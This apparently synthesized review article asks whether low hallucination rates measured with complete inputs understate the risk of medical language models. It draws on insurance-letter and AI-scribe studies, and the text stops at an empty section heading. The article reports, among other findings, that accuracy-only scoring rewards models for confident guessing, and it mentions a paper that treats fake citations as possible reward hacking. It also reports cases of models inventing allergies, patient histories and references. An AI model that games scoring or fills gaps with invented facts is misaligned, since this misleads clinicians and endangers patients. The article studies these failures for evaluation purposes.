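# Do low hallucination rates measured with complete inputs understate the risk of medical language models in practice?

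## What a hallucination rate counts and what it means for a model to fill a gap

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Doctors and software companies use such models to draft letters, write up consultations, summarise records and answer medical questions. The models sometimes make statements that are false or that the material they were given doesn't support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and many medical studies now report a hallucination rate, which is the number of hallucinations per sentence, note, summary, answer or other unit. Some of these rates are close to zero. Several of the lowest come from tests in which the model received every fact it needed.

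Suppose a doctor asks a model to write a letter asking a health insurer to approve a treatment. In one version, the prompt (the text the doctor gives the model) includes the line "severe penicillin allergy", and the model only has to carry it over into the letter. The second version is the same but lacks that line, perhaps because nobody at the practice ever entered the allergy. Medical letters often include a sentence about allergies, and the model was trained on a great many such sentences, so it may well write "no known drug allergies", which is false but reads as smoothly as the true statement would. A test that used only the first version would miss this error.

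The first prompt is a complete input because it contains every fact the task requires. The second has a gap, and a model fills that gap when it supplies the missing fact from its training instead of leaving it out or marking it as unknown. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, found no hallucinations in 135 insurance letters, but they had put all the clinical facts into a structured prompt (a fixed instruction with labelled fields for the facts and a prescribed output format). They warned that incomplete records would probably raise the risk of hallucination.

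### Faithful to the input, or true of the world

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source the model received, and factuality as agreement with what is known about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise separates faithfulness hallucinations from factuality hallucinations. Text can meet one standard and fail the other. If a patient's record wrongly lists an allergy and the model copies it, the text is faithful to the record but false. If the prompt gives no maximum dose for a drug and the model adds the correct one, the addition is unfaithful even though it is true, because the dose wasn't in the source.

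An older study of one-sentence summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), further divided unfaithful statements into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations distort something in the input, while extrinsic ones add something that a reader could not infer from it. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were wrong. That percentage is a poor guide to current models because the 2020 models are long out of date, but the distinction is still useful. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. That error is intrinsic, and a test with complete input can catch it. If a model instead invents a value that is missing from the notes, the hallucination is extrinsic,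 and the input alone cannot show whether the value is true.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every count of hallucinations depends on three choices, which researchers often leave unstated: what serves as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In the case of the missing allergy, the first choice determines whether "no known drug allergies" is a hallucination. If the prompt is the whole truth, the statement is neither true nor false, so it doesn't count under their definition, which covers only false claims. If the truth is what the patient is actually allergic to, and the patient has a drug allergy, the same statement is a hallucination.

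Hallucination here means any statement by a model that is false or that its input does not support. Individual studies define it differently. Kim and colleagues, for instance, include any misleading medical content.

The definition of hallucination can change the measured rate substantially. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) examined notes that a model had drafted from 100 consultation transcripts, as an AI scribe does from a recorded consultation. A second model judged each claim in the notes. When instructed to flag anything the transcript did not state outright, it found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. When instructed to accept medically reasonable inferences and given a medical reference database to consult, it found a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators found 10.4%. Augnito is a vendor with an interest in the lower number, though the human figure supports it. The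 lenient rule accepts "in no acute distress" as a standard summary when the patient's vital signs are normal, even if nobody said so in the consultation. Some would call that ordinary clinical writing, but it is also a mild form of gap filling that the lenient rule doesn't count.

Studies also calculate hallucination rates in different units. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counted the share of cases in which the answer contained at least one hallucination. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* divided invented references by all references and did not count errors in the medical content. If every letter has ten sentences and half of the letters contain one invented sentence, the rate is 5% per sentence and 50% per letter. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a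 review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the definitions differed so much.

### Patient facts and general facts

A patient fact is about one person, such as an allergy, a blood pressure reading or the date of an operation. A general fact holds across patients, such as the billing code for a procedure or what a guideline recommends. Training knowledge is what a model can produce from its training alone. A model can often use it to supply a general fact correctly, but can only use it to guess at a patient fact.

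In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why the two kinds should behave differently. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Any such model can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid by the probability it assigns them. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at this classification. A good model classifies well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but it cannot work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned, because birthdays follow no pattern.

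For arbitrary facts like these, they derive a simpler bound. The hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. (Alan Turing used the share of one-offs in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.) If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times.

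A widely used guideline appears many times in a model's training text, but a particular patient's allergy usually doesn't appear there. The model does have the base rate, which is that most patients have no drug allergy. If it fills the gap with "no known drug allergies", it will be right for most patients but wrong for those who have an allergy, who are the patients for whom the line matters.

Models can also get general facts wrong. Guidelines change, codes can be obscure, and Kim and colleagues list quoting outdated or non-existent protocols as a separate type of hallucination. But somebody can look up a general fact, while finding a missing patient fact requires another record, a test or a conversation with the patient. Research on abstention (declining to answer, or saying that the information is insufficient) has a similar division. *I-CALM* (2026) separates work on questions that the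 given material can't answer from work on questions with a checkable answer that the model lacks.

Studies have documented models filling gaps with details they could not have known. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested models on rewriting clinical notes stripped of names and dates, and the models sometimes made up new ones. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, the system reported in one output that there were no signs of dehydration when the note did not record hydration status. The researchers classified this as a contradiction of the documentation, although strictly the note contained nothing to contradict.

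The clearest example of models filling gaps with what a document would usually contain comes from outside the clinic. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, which covers software that extracts data from research papers, reports that models made up numbers of participants. It also reports that models with extra training on randomised trials produced the details expected of a trial when they processed papers that were not trials.

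### What a model can do with a gap

A model that lacks the allergy has four options:

- It can invent a value, such as "no known drug allergies".
- It can mark the fact as unknown, for example with "allergies: not recorded". This is a form of abstention.
- It can leave the subject out, so that the letter does not mention allergies.
- It can ask the doctor before it writes the letter. A prompt that demands only the finished text rules this out.

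Only the first option adds to a hallucination count. The other three score the same, although they differ greatly for the person who has to use the letter. A reader who finds no mention of allergies may assume there are none, whereas a doctor who reads "not recorded" knows what to check.

An omission is a relevant fact that was in the input but is missing from the output, so leaving out a fact the model never had is not an omission. Omissions can be frequent even where hallucinations are rare. In the study of rewritten notes, about 90% of a Llama model's factual claims were correct, but its notes preserved only about 59% of the facts in the original notes.

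Telling a model that it may answer "unknown" helps, but how much depends heavily on the model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, using a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The best model, gpt-5-nano, classed 99.5% of them as unknown. The worst, a small Llama model, assigned 92% of them to a category as if they were real. Across all models, about a third of the answers were hallucinations.

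### Why models tend to guess

Models fill gaps partly because of pretraining. A program that continues text plausibly will follow the word "Allergies" with something that usually comes after it. Later training corrects much of this, but not all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of what remains to how developers and researchers score models. Their 2026 article opens with an example in which three popular chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. Each confidently gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked for context.

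Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing scores more whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)·L on average, which beats abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3.

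Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most of the rest. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four widely used tests of general ability, which give no credit for declining to answer.

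Some experimental evidence supports this account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward during training for saying "I don't know", and wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. Liu and colleagues object that abstention removes the false statement but leaves the task undone.

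The first of these disputes is easier to settle when the missing information is a fact about the patient. No model can retrieve an allergy that is in neither its input nor its training text, so greater knowledge will not help, and we can change only how the model behaves when it does not know. Liu and colleagues' objection still holds, because someone has to find out about the allergy.

### The rate in practice

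Let g be the share of cases that have a gap, h0 the hallucination rate with complete input, and h1 the rate when there is a gap. Then

rate in practice = (1 − g)·h0 + g·h1

which is the same as h0 + g·(h1 − h0). A test with complete input measures h0 and nothing else. The amount it misses is g·(h1 − h0), so it understates the rate in practice when h1 is higher than h0 and gaps are common enough to matter.

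Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) provide a non-medical example in *HalluWorld*. They gave models long logs of commands typed into a computer and asked 529 questions about them. The right answer to about a fifth of the questions was "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of these wrong, compared with 0.9% of the questions whose answer was in plain view and an average of about 1.6% across all four kinds of answerable question. Its overall error rate was 5.9%, so a test without the "cannot determine" questions would have reported a rate just over a quarter as high. If only 1% of the questions had been of that kind, the overall rate would have been about 1.8%, and leaving them out would have made little difference.

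The same study also shows that h1 need not be higher. In a much simpler setting, small simulated rooms described in text, GPT-5.5 answered 0.1% of questions about the limits of what it could observe incorrectly, compared with 0.4% of questions about things directly in view. Leaving out the questions about those limits would have made the model look slightly worse. Whether a gap raises the rate, and by how much, needs to be measured for each task and model.

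Few medical studies run the same task with less and with more input. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* did so with chatbots that interpreted medical images. Hallucinations appeared in 1,026 of 1,260 assessments (81%) without clinical context and in 849 of 1,260 (67%) with it. The difference is consistent with the concern about gaps, but it is only a rough estimate of h1 − h0, because the chatbots had the image in both conditions and the added context may simply have hinted at the right finding. The rate was also very high even with context, unlike in a study that reports zero.

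The two rates in the formula must use the same definition and unit. A gap counts towards g only if the task requires the missing fact, so the same electronic health record (a patient's digital file at a hospital or practice) can be complete for one letter and incomplete for another. How often real records lack a required fact must be estimated from studies of real records. An h0 measured on tidy invented cases may not hold for real records that are complete but long and badly organised.

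The formula also gives every hallucination the same weight, so an invented fax number counts as much as an invented "no known drug allergies". Kim and colleagues use a severity scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic), and two systems with the same hallucination rate could produce hallucinations at opposite ends of that scale.

The formula also doesn't cover whether anybody notices the error before it does harm. Kim and colleagues observe that experts are more likely than lay readers to spot subtle medical errors. Expertise may help less when a model fills a gap, because the invented statement can be medically sound but untrue of this patient. A doctor who checks the letter against the record will find no line that contradicts it, and has to notice that a line is missing. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a clinical review, warns of fabrication, particularly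 when the record is sparse, and therefore asks for a link back to the source record and explicit sign-off by a clinician before a model's summary may change an allergy entry.

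## Insurance letters written from complete case descriptions

Health insurers in the United States often require doctors to request approval before they will pay for an expensive drug, scan or operation, which is known as prior authorization. The doctor's office sends the insurer the diagnosis, the proposed treatment and the reasons the patient needs it, often as a letter, and can appeal if the insurer refuses. Many insurers also impose step therapy, which AJMC (2026) describes as requiring patients to fail on older or cheaper drugs before the insurer covers the one their doctor prescribed.

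Doctors and insurers disagree about the value of prior authorization. According to AcademyHealth (2026), 29% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2024 survey reported a serious adverse event tied to it, while the insurers' association AHIP calls it "a vital patient safeguard". Awan and Raza cite an industry figure of 43 requests a week for the average practice and estimate that each letter takes 20 to 30 minutes, which makes a model that drafts them appealing.

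An insurance letter needs both patient facts, such as the treatments already tried, and general facts, such as billing codes, trial results and the insurer's rules.

### What the models received

Awan and Raza used 45 invented patients, nine each in rheumatology, psychiatry, oncology, cardiology and orthopedics. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one letter per patient, for a total of 135. The researchers chose these mid-tier models because a small practice could afford to run them in volume. The models' makers have since released stronger ones. Awan and Raza set the temperature to 0, which makes a model produce its most probable next word almost every time. One run at that setting doesn't show how much the letters would vary in ordinary use.

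Every prompt had the same four parts:

- a role, that of a specialist in prior authorization
- the patient's age, sex and insurance plan
- the diagnosis with its code, the requested treatment with dose and frequency, and the full clinical history, including the dose, duration and outcome of every earlier treatment
- an instruction to write a complete letter that would go directly to the insurer, and to return nothing else

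The last part effectively prevented the model from asking the doctor a question. A model that lacked a fact could still leave a bracketed blank in the letter, but it could not add a note explaining the problem.

The cases were also cleaner than most medical records, which rarely go through two rounds of correction before a model reads them. A review for clinical realism led to corrections across 14 diagnosis codes and updates to drug doses. A later audit found six more errors, including a miscalculated stroke-risk score.

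The researchers withheld one field, the insurer's most likely reason for refusal. In a rheumatology case, this might be that the insurer wants proof that two conventional drugs have failed before it will pay for a biologic (a newer and much more expensive type of drug). A doctor's software usually wouldn't have that information either, so the omission was realistic.

The letters scored close to the maximum of 12 points, with averages of 11.98 for Claude, 11.82 for Gemini and 11.69 for GPT-4o. Each letter could earn up to two points on each of six criteria: clinical accuracy, the argument for medical necessity, the record of earlier treatments, anticipation of the insurer's objection, structure and professional quality. The paper reports perfect scores for 44 of Claude's 45 letters, but this conflicts with its list of four scenarios in which all three models fell short, since Claude would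 then have at least four imperfect letters.

### How the study arrived at zero

The hallucination check was separate from the scores. It covered five categories:

- drug names that were not in the scenario
- invented clinical trials or citations
- clinical data, such as lab values, scores and doses, that were not in the scenario
- wrong diagnosis codes in place of those supplied
- fabricated details of insurer policy

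The researchers selected five letters, one per specialty, for detailed manual review. Two came from GPT-4o, two from Claude and one from Gemini. They compared every drug name, dose, clinical value and trial citation in these letters with the scenario and found that it supported all of them. They report zero confirmed hallucinations across all 135 letters.

The paper doesn't explain how the other 130 were searched. It mentions a false alarm in which "citalopram" was found in a psychiatry letter only because it is part of "escitalopram", the drug the patient had taken. This suggests automated text matching, which can find a drug that doesn't belong in a letter but is much worse at finding an invented event described in ordinary words, such as "she tolerated the first infusion well".

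Awan and Raza also audited the scores line by line to find correct content that the automated scorer had missed because of its wording, for instance where a letter spelled out "right heart catheterization" and the scorer expected "RHC". All 62 corrections raised scores. The audit might also have exposed a glaring invention, but Awan and Raza acknowledge that they did not systematically look for scores that were too high.

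The categories also leave gaps. A false statement such as "No known drug allergies" could have passed the check, because it is not a drug name, a trial, a lab value, a diagnosis code or an insurer's policy. Policy details were on the list of categories, but the researchers do not mention them among the items they compared in the five letters.

The letters may have contained no hallucinations. A finding of zero is plausible for the facts in the prompt, which included the diagnosis, doses and treatment history, because current models copy such details well. It is weaker evidence about everything else in the letters.

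### How much a count of zero can rule out

Even a perfect check of 135 letters could miss a low hallucination rate by luck. Suppose a share p of all such letters contains a hallucination. If the letters are independent of one another, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 135 letters the bound is about 2.2%. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer when n is large.) If the true rate were any higher, the chance of finding no hallucinations in 135 letters would be less than one in twenty. Even on the most favorable reading, the study can't exclude a rate of 2.2%, which at 43 letters a week would mean about one letter with a hallucination every week.

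The 135 letters aren't fully independent, because three models wrote about each patient. If one case tends to mislead all three, its three letters provide little more information than one would. Counting scenarios instead of letters gives n = 45 and a bound of 6.4%, which also applies to each model separately, since each wrote 45 letters. For the five letters that somebody compared with the scenario item by item, the bound is 45%. Only one of those five was Gemini's, so the bound for Gemini is 95%, which is almost uninformative.

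These bounds also assume that the check catches every hallucination. If it catches only a share s of the letters that contain one, each bound must be divided by s. A check that caught half of these letters would raise the 2.2% bound to 4.4%, and one that caught a quarter would raise it to nearly 9%. Nobody has measured s for this study. The simplest way to measure it would be to plant known errors in some of the letters and count how many the check finds.

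A bound below 1% would require 299 independent letters, all thoroughly checked and found free of hallucinations. The bound would apply only to letters written from complete inputs, so it would limit h0 in the formula from the previous section but leave h1 unknown.

### Facts the prompt left out

The prompt included the full clinical story but not everything an insurer expects in the letter. Awan and Raza counted how many letters contained various extra items. The figures below are out of 45 letters per model.

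| Item in the letter | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Clinical trial citations | 18 | 24 | 26 |
| Reference to FDA approval | 10 | 28 | 22 |
| Place of service | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Length of authorization requested | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Billing codes, which identify the procedure, drug or device the insurer is paying for, are the clearest case. As the paper describes it, the prompt gave a diagnosis code, which identifies the illness, but no billing code. Yet 45 of the 135 letters contained one. Unless a code appeared in a patient's history, the model must have supplied it from training. The study counted the letters that contained billing codes but reports no check of whether the codes were correct. Its hallucination check covered only diagnosis codes.

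It is hard to say how often such codes are wrong, because the available tests use a harder task. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that recent benchmarks commonly find exact matches in only 30–45% of cases, along with codes that don't exist. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* tested the same versions of Claude and Gemini on 120 cases and gave credit only for the full set of procedure codes. Claude got 21.7% right and Gemini 31.7%, but human auditors got only 42.5%. On the 40 simplest cases, Gemini got 62.5% and the auditors 65%.

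Newer models still make many mistakes in medical coding. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopedic notes, and the accompanying *HCPCS/CPT Code Analysis Report* (2025) found that 60–67% of the codes they gave were correct. On Vals AI's *MedCode*, a benchmark for medical billing support, the best model scored 63.57% as of late October 2026. HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026) reports a much better result on 90 hand-surgery charts, where models got 91.5% of procedure codes right.

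A letter usually asks for one named treatment and may need only one or two codes. If the treatment is common, its code will have appeared many times in the training text, so by Kalai and colleagues' argument the model should do fairly well. Applying a 35% or 40% error rate to these letters would be wrong. But if a third of the 45 letters with billing codes contained a wrong code, the study's hallucination rate would be 15 in 135, or 11%, instead of zero.

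The trial citations are harder to interpret because the scenarios mentioned some of the trials. For example, Gemini's oncology letter cited KEYNOTE-024, which was in the prompt. The paper doesn't report how many of the 68 letters with trial citations took them from the prompt and how many from training.

Place of service means where this patient will have the treatment. A model can sometimes infer the type of place from the treatment, but it can't know which clinic or hospital the doctor has in mind. Similarly, it can sometimes infer a suitable follow-up plan, but it can't know the doctor's. The 12 Claude letters with a follow-up plan may have repeated something in the history, or Claude may have made up a sensible plan.

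The structure score also required the physician's details, a date and a signature block, none of which appears in the paper's description of the prompt. Nearly all of Claude's letters earned full marks, so they must have had something in those places. The paper doesn't report whether Claude used placeholders or invented the details. It may well have used placeholders such as "[Physician name]", which are harmless because the doctor can see what to fill in, but an invented name or date would be a hallucination.

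Awan and Raza treat missing codes and plans as a weakness, which they are for an insurer's purposes. When measuring hallucinations, though, these omissions are closer to an advantage. GPT-4o had the lowest score and left out the most, but a letter with no billing code can't contain a false one. Awan and Raza would prefer to take codes and insurer rules from databases instead of from the model.

### Insurer rules as a test of training knowledge

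The researchers deliberately withheld the insurer's likely objection. A letter earned full marks for anticipating it only if it addressed a requirement that the prompt didn't mention. This was the only part of the main scoring designed to test what the models knew from training, and it showed the largest differences between them.

Most of the difference came from step therapy. In 16 scenarios, the likely objection was that the patient hadn't tried enough other drugs. Claude earned full marks in 15 of these and Gemini in 14, but GPT-4o in only 8. In the other 29 scenarios, all three models earned full marks more than 85% of the time. GPT-4o had the same treatment histories as the other two and reproduced them accurately, but it often failed to tell the insurer that those treatments met the insurer's requirement.

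All three models lost marks on a request for knee injections under a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people. The insurer would want proof that steroid injections and physical therapy had failed. Each letter included the relevant history, but none related it to that requirement. The paper attributes such failures to criteria that insurers publish inconsistently and apply at their discretion, and recommends that software flag these requests for a clinician.

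GPT-4o's misses were therefore mostly omissions, which don't add to a hallucination count. Its successes are harder to classify, because a letter that correctly says an insurer requires two drugs to have failed makes a true statement that its input doesn't support. Under a strict test of faithfulness, that statement is a hallucination, but here it earned points.

The scoring also rewarded a letter for addressing the expected objection, but nothing in the published rubric deducts points for stating another rule that the insurer doesn't have. The scores therefore measure how often the models guessed the right requirement, without counting the requirements they made up.

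### Letters in which the model chose the codes or references

In another study, the prompt left more to the model. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters for kidney patients. Their prompt described the case but told the model to choose the diagnosis code itself and to cite at least one source with a full web address. Two investigators independently read every letter, and a third settled disagreements.

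They counted one letter with a false statement, which cited a trial of an anemia drug to support a drug that lowers phosphate. They counted wrong codes and faulty references separately. Six letters had a coding error, one cited data on a different drug from the one requested, and one had a broken link. Wrong codes count as hallucinations under the definition used here, so the rate is at least 6 in 29 (21%) rather than 1 in 29.

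Most of the coding errors concerned the stage of kidney disease. The scenarios gave kidney function values that correspond to stage 3a, but the model used the code for stage 3b, so the error was in its general knowledge rather than in the facts about the patient. In Awan and Raza's study, where the prompt supplied the diagnosis code, the models almost always reproduced it correctly. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, specialties and graders, but it fits the idea that a low error rate can depend on what the prompt supplies.

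References were a bigger problem in *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures* (McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2026), in which four models wrote appeals for a simulated patient whose insurer had refused a radiology procedure. The letters contained 44 references. ChatGPT-4o fabricated 29% of its references, and the other three models fabricated 80% of theirs. According to Radiology Business' *Large language models offer potential for helping appeal denied radiology claims*, the study included only 12 letters, each read by four radiologists.

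The radiologists flagged hallucinations in 16 of these 48 assessments. They flagged them in 58% of the assessments of ChatGPT-4o's letters, whereas Awan and Raza found none in GPT-4o's 45 letters. Twelve letters about one scenario are too few for a reliable rate, and the radiologists agreed poorly with one another when they scored the letters' content. Still, these specialists read every letter, checked every reference and found many errors, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from how carefully the letters were checked.

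### Sparse prompts and incomplete records

Awan and Raza expect more hallucinations when records are incomplete, but they call the rate in that case an open question. They propose testing models on real authorization requests, with patients' identities removed, to see whether the results hold for incomplete records and ambiguous histories.

Starting from real requests that practices have already sent would be a clear improvement, but a study that did this could miss many of the gaps in the records. A sent request may be tidier than the record behind it, because somebody has looked up the missing test result or phoned another clinic. It would be better to start from the record as it stood when the doctor ordered the treatment.

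An earlier study, *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services* (Kiser, Waters and colleagues, 2024), tested models on ten prompts with minimal background and ten with complete histories. Three radiation oncologists scored the letters without knowing which model had written them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 with web search all had a median score of 4 out of 4 for clinical details, a score given to letters that included everything in the prompt and invented nothing. For most models and measures, the scores for short and full prompts did not differ significantly.

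This is the best evidence against the concern about gaps in letters of this kind, and it comes from models that are now very old. But with only ten prompts of each type, the study could easily miss a moderate difference, and some letters could contain inventions even with a median of 4. A short prompt also doesn't necessarily create a gap, because a model can write a short, general letter or leave a blank, as GPT-4 did in one letter by writing "[Policy Number]" instead of a number.

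After Kiser and colleagues gave a fourth model, GPT-3.5, extra training on 53 real appeal letters, its median score for clinical details fell to 1, the lowest possible. Asked for a letter about a patient with prostate cancer, it made up his age, the date of his diagnosis and a list of other illnesses. Real appeal letters are full of such details, so the extra training may have taught the model to include them even when the prompt didn't. Some of its writing was also nonsense, so the model was badly damaged as well as overconfident. Still, the result shows that when a prompt omits clinical details, one model may leave a blank while another invents a medical history.

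*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with missing documents since then. It tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software over many steps, on simulated patients in a simulated hospital system. In 17 of the 25 prior authorization tasks, the request lacked a required document or the record lacked required evidence. For example, one patient with lung cancer needed a scan, but no note explained how the result would change his treatment. The agent was supposed to notice this and ask the doctor to add the explanation to the notes.

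Of 2,250 attempts at these tasks, 298 succeeded. The researchers classed only 10 attempts as hallucination failures and 417 as cases in which the agent got stuck, ran out of time or refused to act. Unlike the letter-writing models, the agents could ask for missing information.

The figure of 10 is probably too low, however. Each attempt received only one label, and those that ran out of time were labelled as timeouts before anyone checked them for invented facts. Chen and colleagues also required a direct quotation before they called something a hallucination. The 417 aren't all cases of sensible caution either, since nearly half of the attempts in that category across the whole benchmark were timeouts.

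Duke University's health system uses a tool that reads a patient's real electronic health record and compares it with the insurer's criteria, which the developers supply. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations*, the tool made 7 errors on 970 criteria in 83 past cases. Dutta (2026), in *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant*, reports 100% agreement on 30 cases for one of the three drugs and 99% on 31 cases for another.

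Those are impressive numbers for real records, but they aren't a hallucination rate for letters. The tool's authorization status was correct in all 83 cases, and its 7 errors concerned supporting documentation. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports no scoring of the text in the letters. The cases were also partly used for development, because when the tool's output differed from the reference answer, the team reviewed the case, adjusted the prompt or the data and tested it again. The tool drafts a letter only when the records show that the patient meets every criterion. Otherwise, it displays a message to stop and lists the unmet criteria. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often models invent facts in authorization letters written from real records with gaps.

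## Consultation notes written from full transcripts

After a consultation, a doctor has to record what the patient reported, what the examination showed, what may be wrong and what should happen next. In an AI scribe, speech recognition software transcribes the recording and a language model drafts this note from the transcript. Many scribes use the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). The doctor should check the draft before it enters the patient's record.

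Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported an often-quoted hallucination rate for notes written from full transcripts in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested GPT-4 in 18 configurations of prompt and workflow, and clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of reported hallucination rates from this 1.47% to 61.6%.

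All seven authors list the British scribe company TORTUS as an affiliation, so they had an interest in a low hallucination rate. The model dates from early 2024 and is now very old.

### How clinicians labelled the errors

According to *CREOLA*, TORTUS's own account of the study, clinicians compared each note with its transcript. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the consultation supported it, and a clinically important sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. The team then consolidated the clinicians' reviews and assessed how much harm each error could do.

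An error was major if, uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. The team also rated severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and estimated how likely the harm was. These ratings are for the worst case, in which the doctor accepts the draft without reading it. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%).

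The clinicians applied a fairly strict standard, so a lenient definition doesn't explain the 1.47% rate. They flagged one assessment of a chronic cough as a minor hallucination because nobody had stated it in the consultation, though they noted that it was accurate. Augnito's comparison of two rules showed that strict labelling can inflate a rate several times over. *Beyond Literal Summarization* also cites earlier research that found rates of 15–35% in clinical notes, and criticises such studies for ignoring legitimate inference.

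TORTUS reports that major hallucinations were most frequent in the plan (21%), the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These figures add up to only 37%, so they are probably shares of all 191 hallucinations. If so, they represent 40, 20 and 10 sentences, or 70 of the 84 major hallucinations.

Two things could explain why major errors are concentrated in the plan and assessment. An error there bears directly on treatment, so it is more likely to meet the definition of major. These sections also record the doctor's reasoning, which the doctor may never have said aloud.

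### Rates per sentence and per note

Doctors sign whole notes, so the rate per note matters more to them than the rate per sentence. The notes averaged about 29 sentences (12,999 divided by 450), and 191 hallucinations in 450 notes is 0.42 per note. If each sentence has the same chance r of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of notes with n sentences that contain at least one is

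share of notes = 1 − (1 − r)^n

With r = 1.47% and n = 29, that is about 35%. The same conversion works for the other errors.

| Error | Published count | Rate per sentence | Errors per note | Share of notes if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.19 | 17% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 | 98% |
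| Major omissions | 286 | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 0.64 | 47% |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note, although the published percentages differ by a factor of only a little over two. The omission rate is a percentage of the sentences in the transcript, which had about 110, while the hallucination rate is a percentage of the sentences in the note, which had only 29.

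The last column assumes that errors are spread randomly across notes, but they probably aren't. A confusing consultation or a poor prompt can cause several errors in the same note, and a misunderstanding in the history can be repeated in the assessment. The more of the 191 hallucinations that share a note, the fewer notes are affected. If each affected note had one hallucination, 191 notes (42%) would be affected, compared with about 96 (21%) if each had two.

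Omissions were clearly clustered, since one configuration produced 61 of the 286 major ones. Khalil's *Hardening The Shell* gives figures that allow a rough check for hallucinations. TORTUS ran several commercial scribes on 50 consultations and published both the average number of hallucinations per note and the share of notes without any. One product averaged 0.66 per note. If hallucinations occurred independently, 48% of its notes would contain at least one, but only 34% did. Another product averaged 1.00 per note, and 64% of its notes contained at least one, close to the 63% expected under independence. Clustering as strong as the first product's would lower the 35% figure for Asgari and colleagues' notes to about 25%.

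Awan and Raza's rate of zero was per letter. Counted per document, the scribe's rate is roughly 25–35%, so the two studies differ by much more than 1.47 percentage points. TORTUS now makes a similar point in its own marketing, warning in *Welcome to The Shell* that even a "2% error rate" can be unsafe when every note concerns a real patient.

According to *CuraView* (2026), about 40% of the sentences in radiology reports written by high-performing models may contain hallucinations. This rate and the 1.47% are both per sentence, so the difference must come from something other than the unit, such as the task, the model or the checking. An obvious candidate is that a scribe has the facts in words, while a model writing a radiology report has to find them in an image.

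### What the transcripts left out

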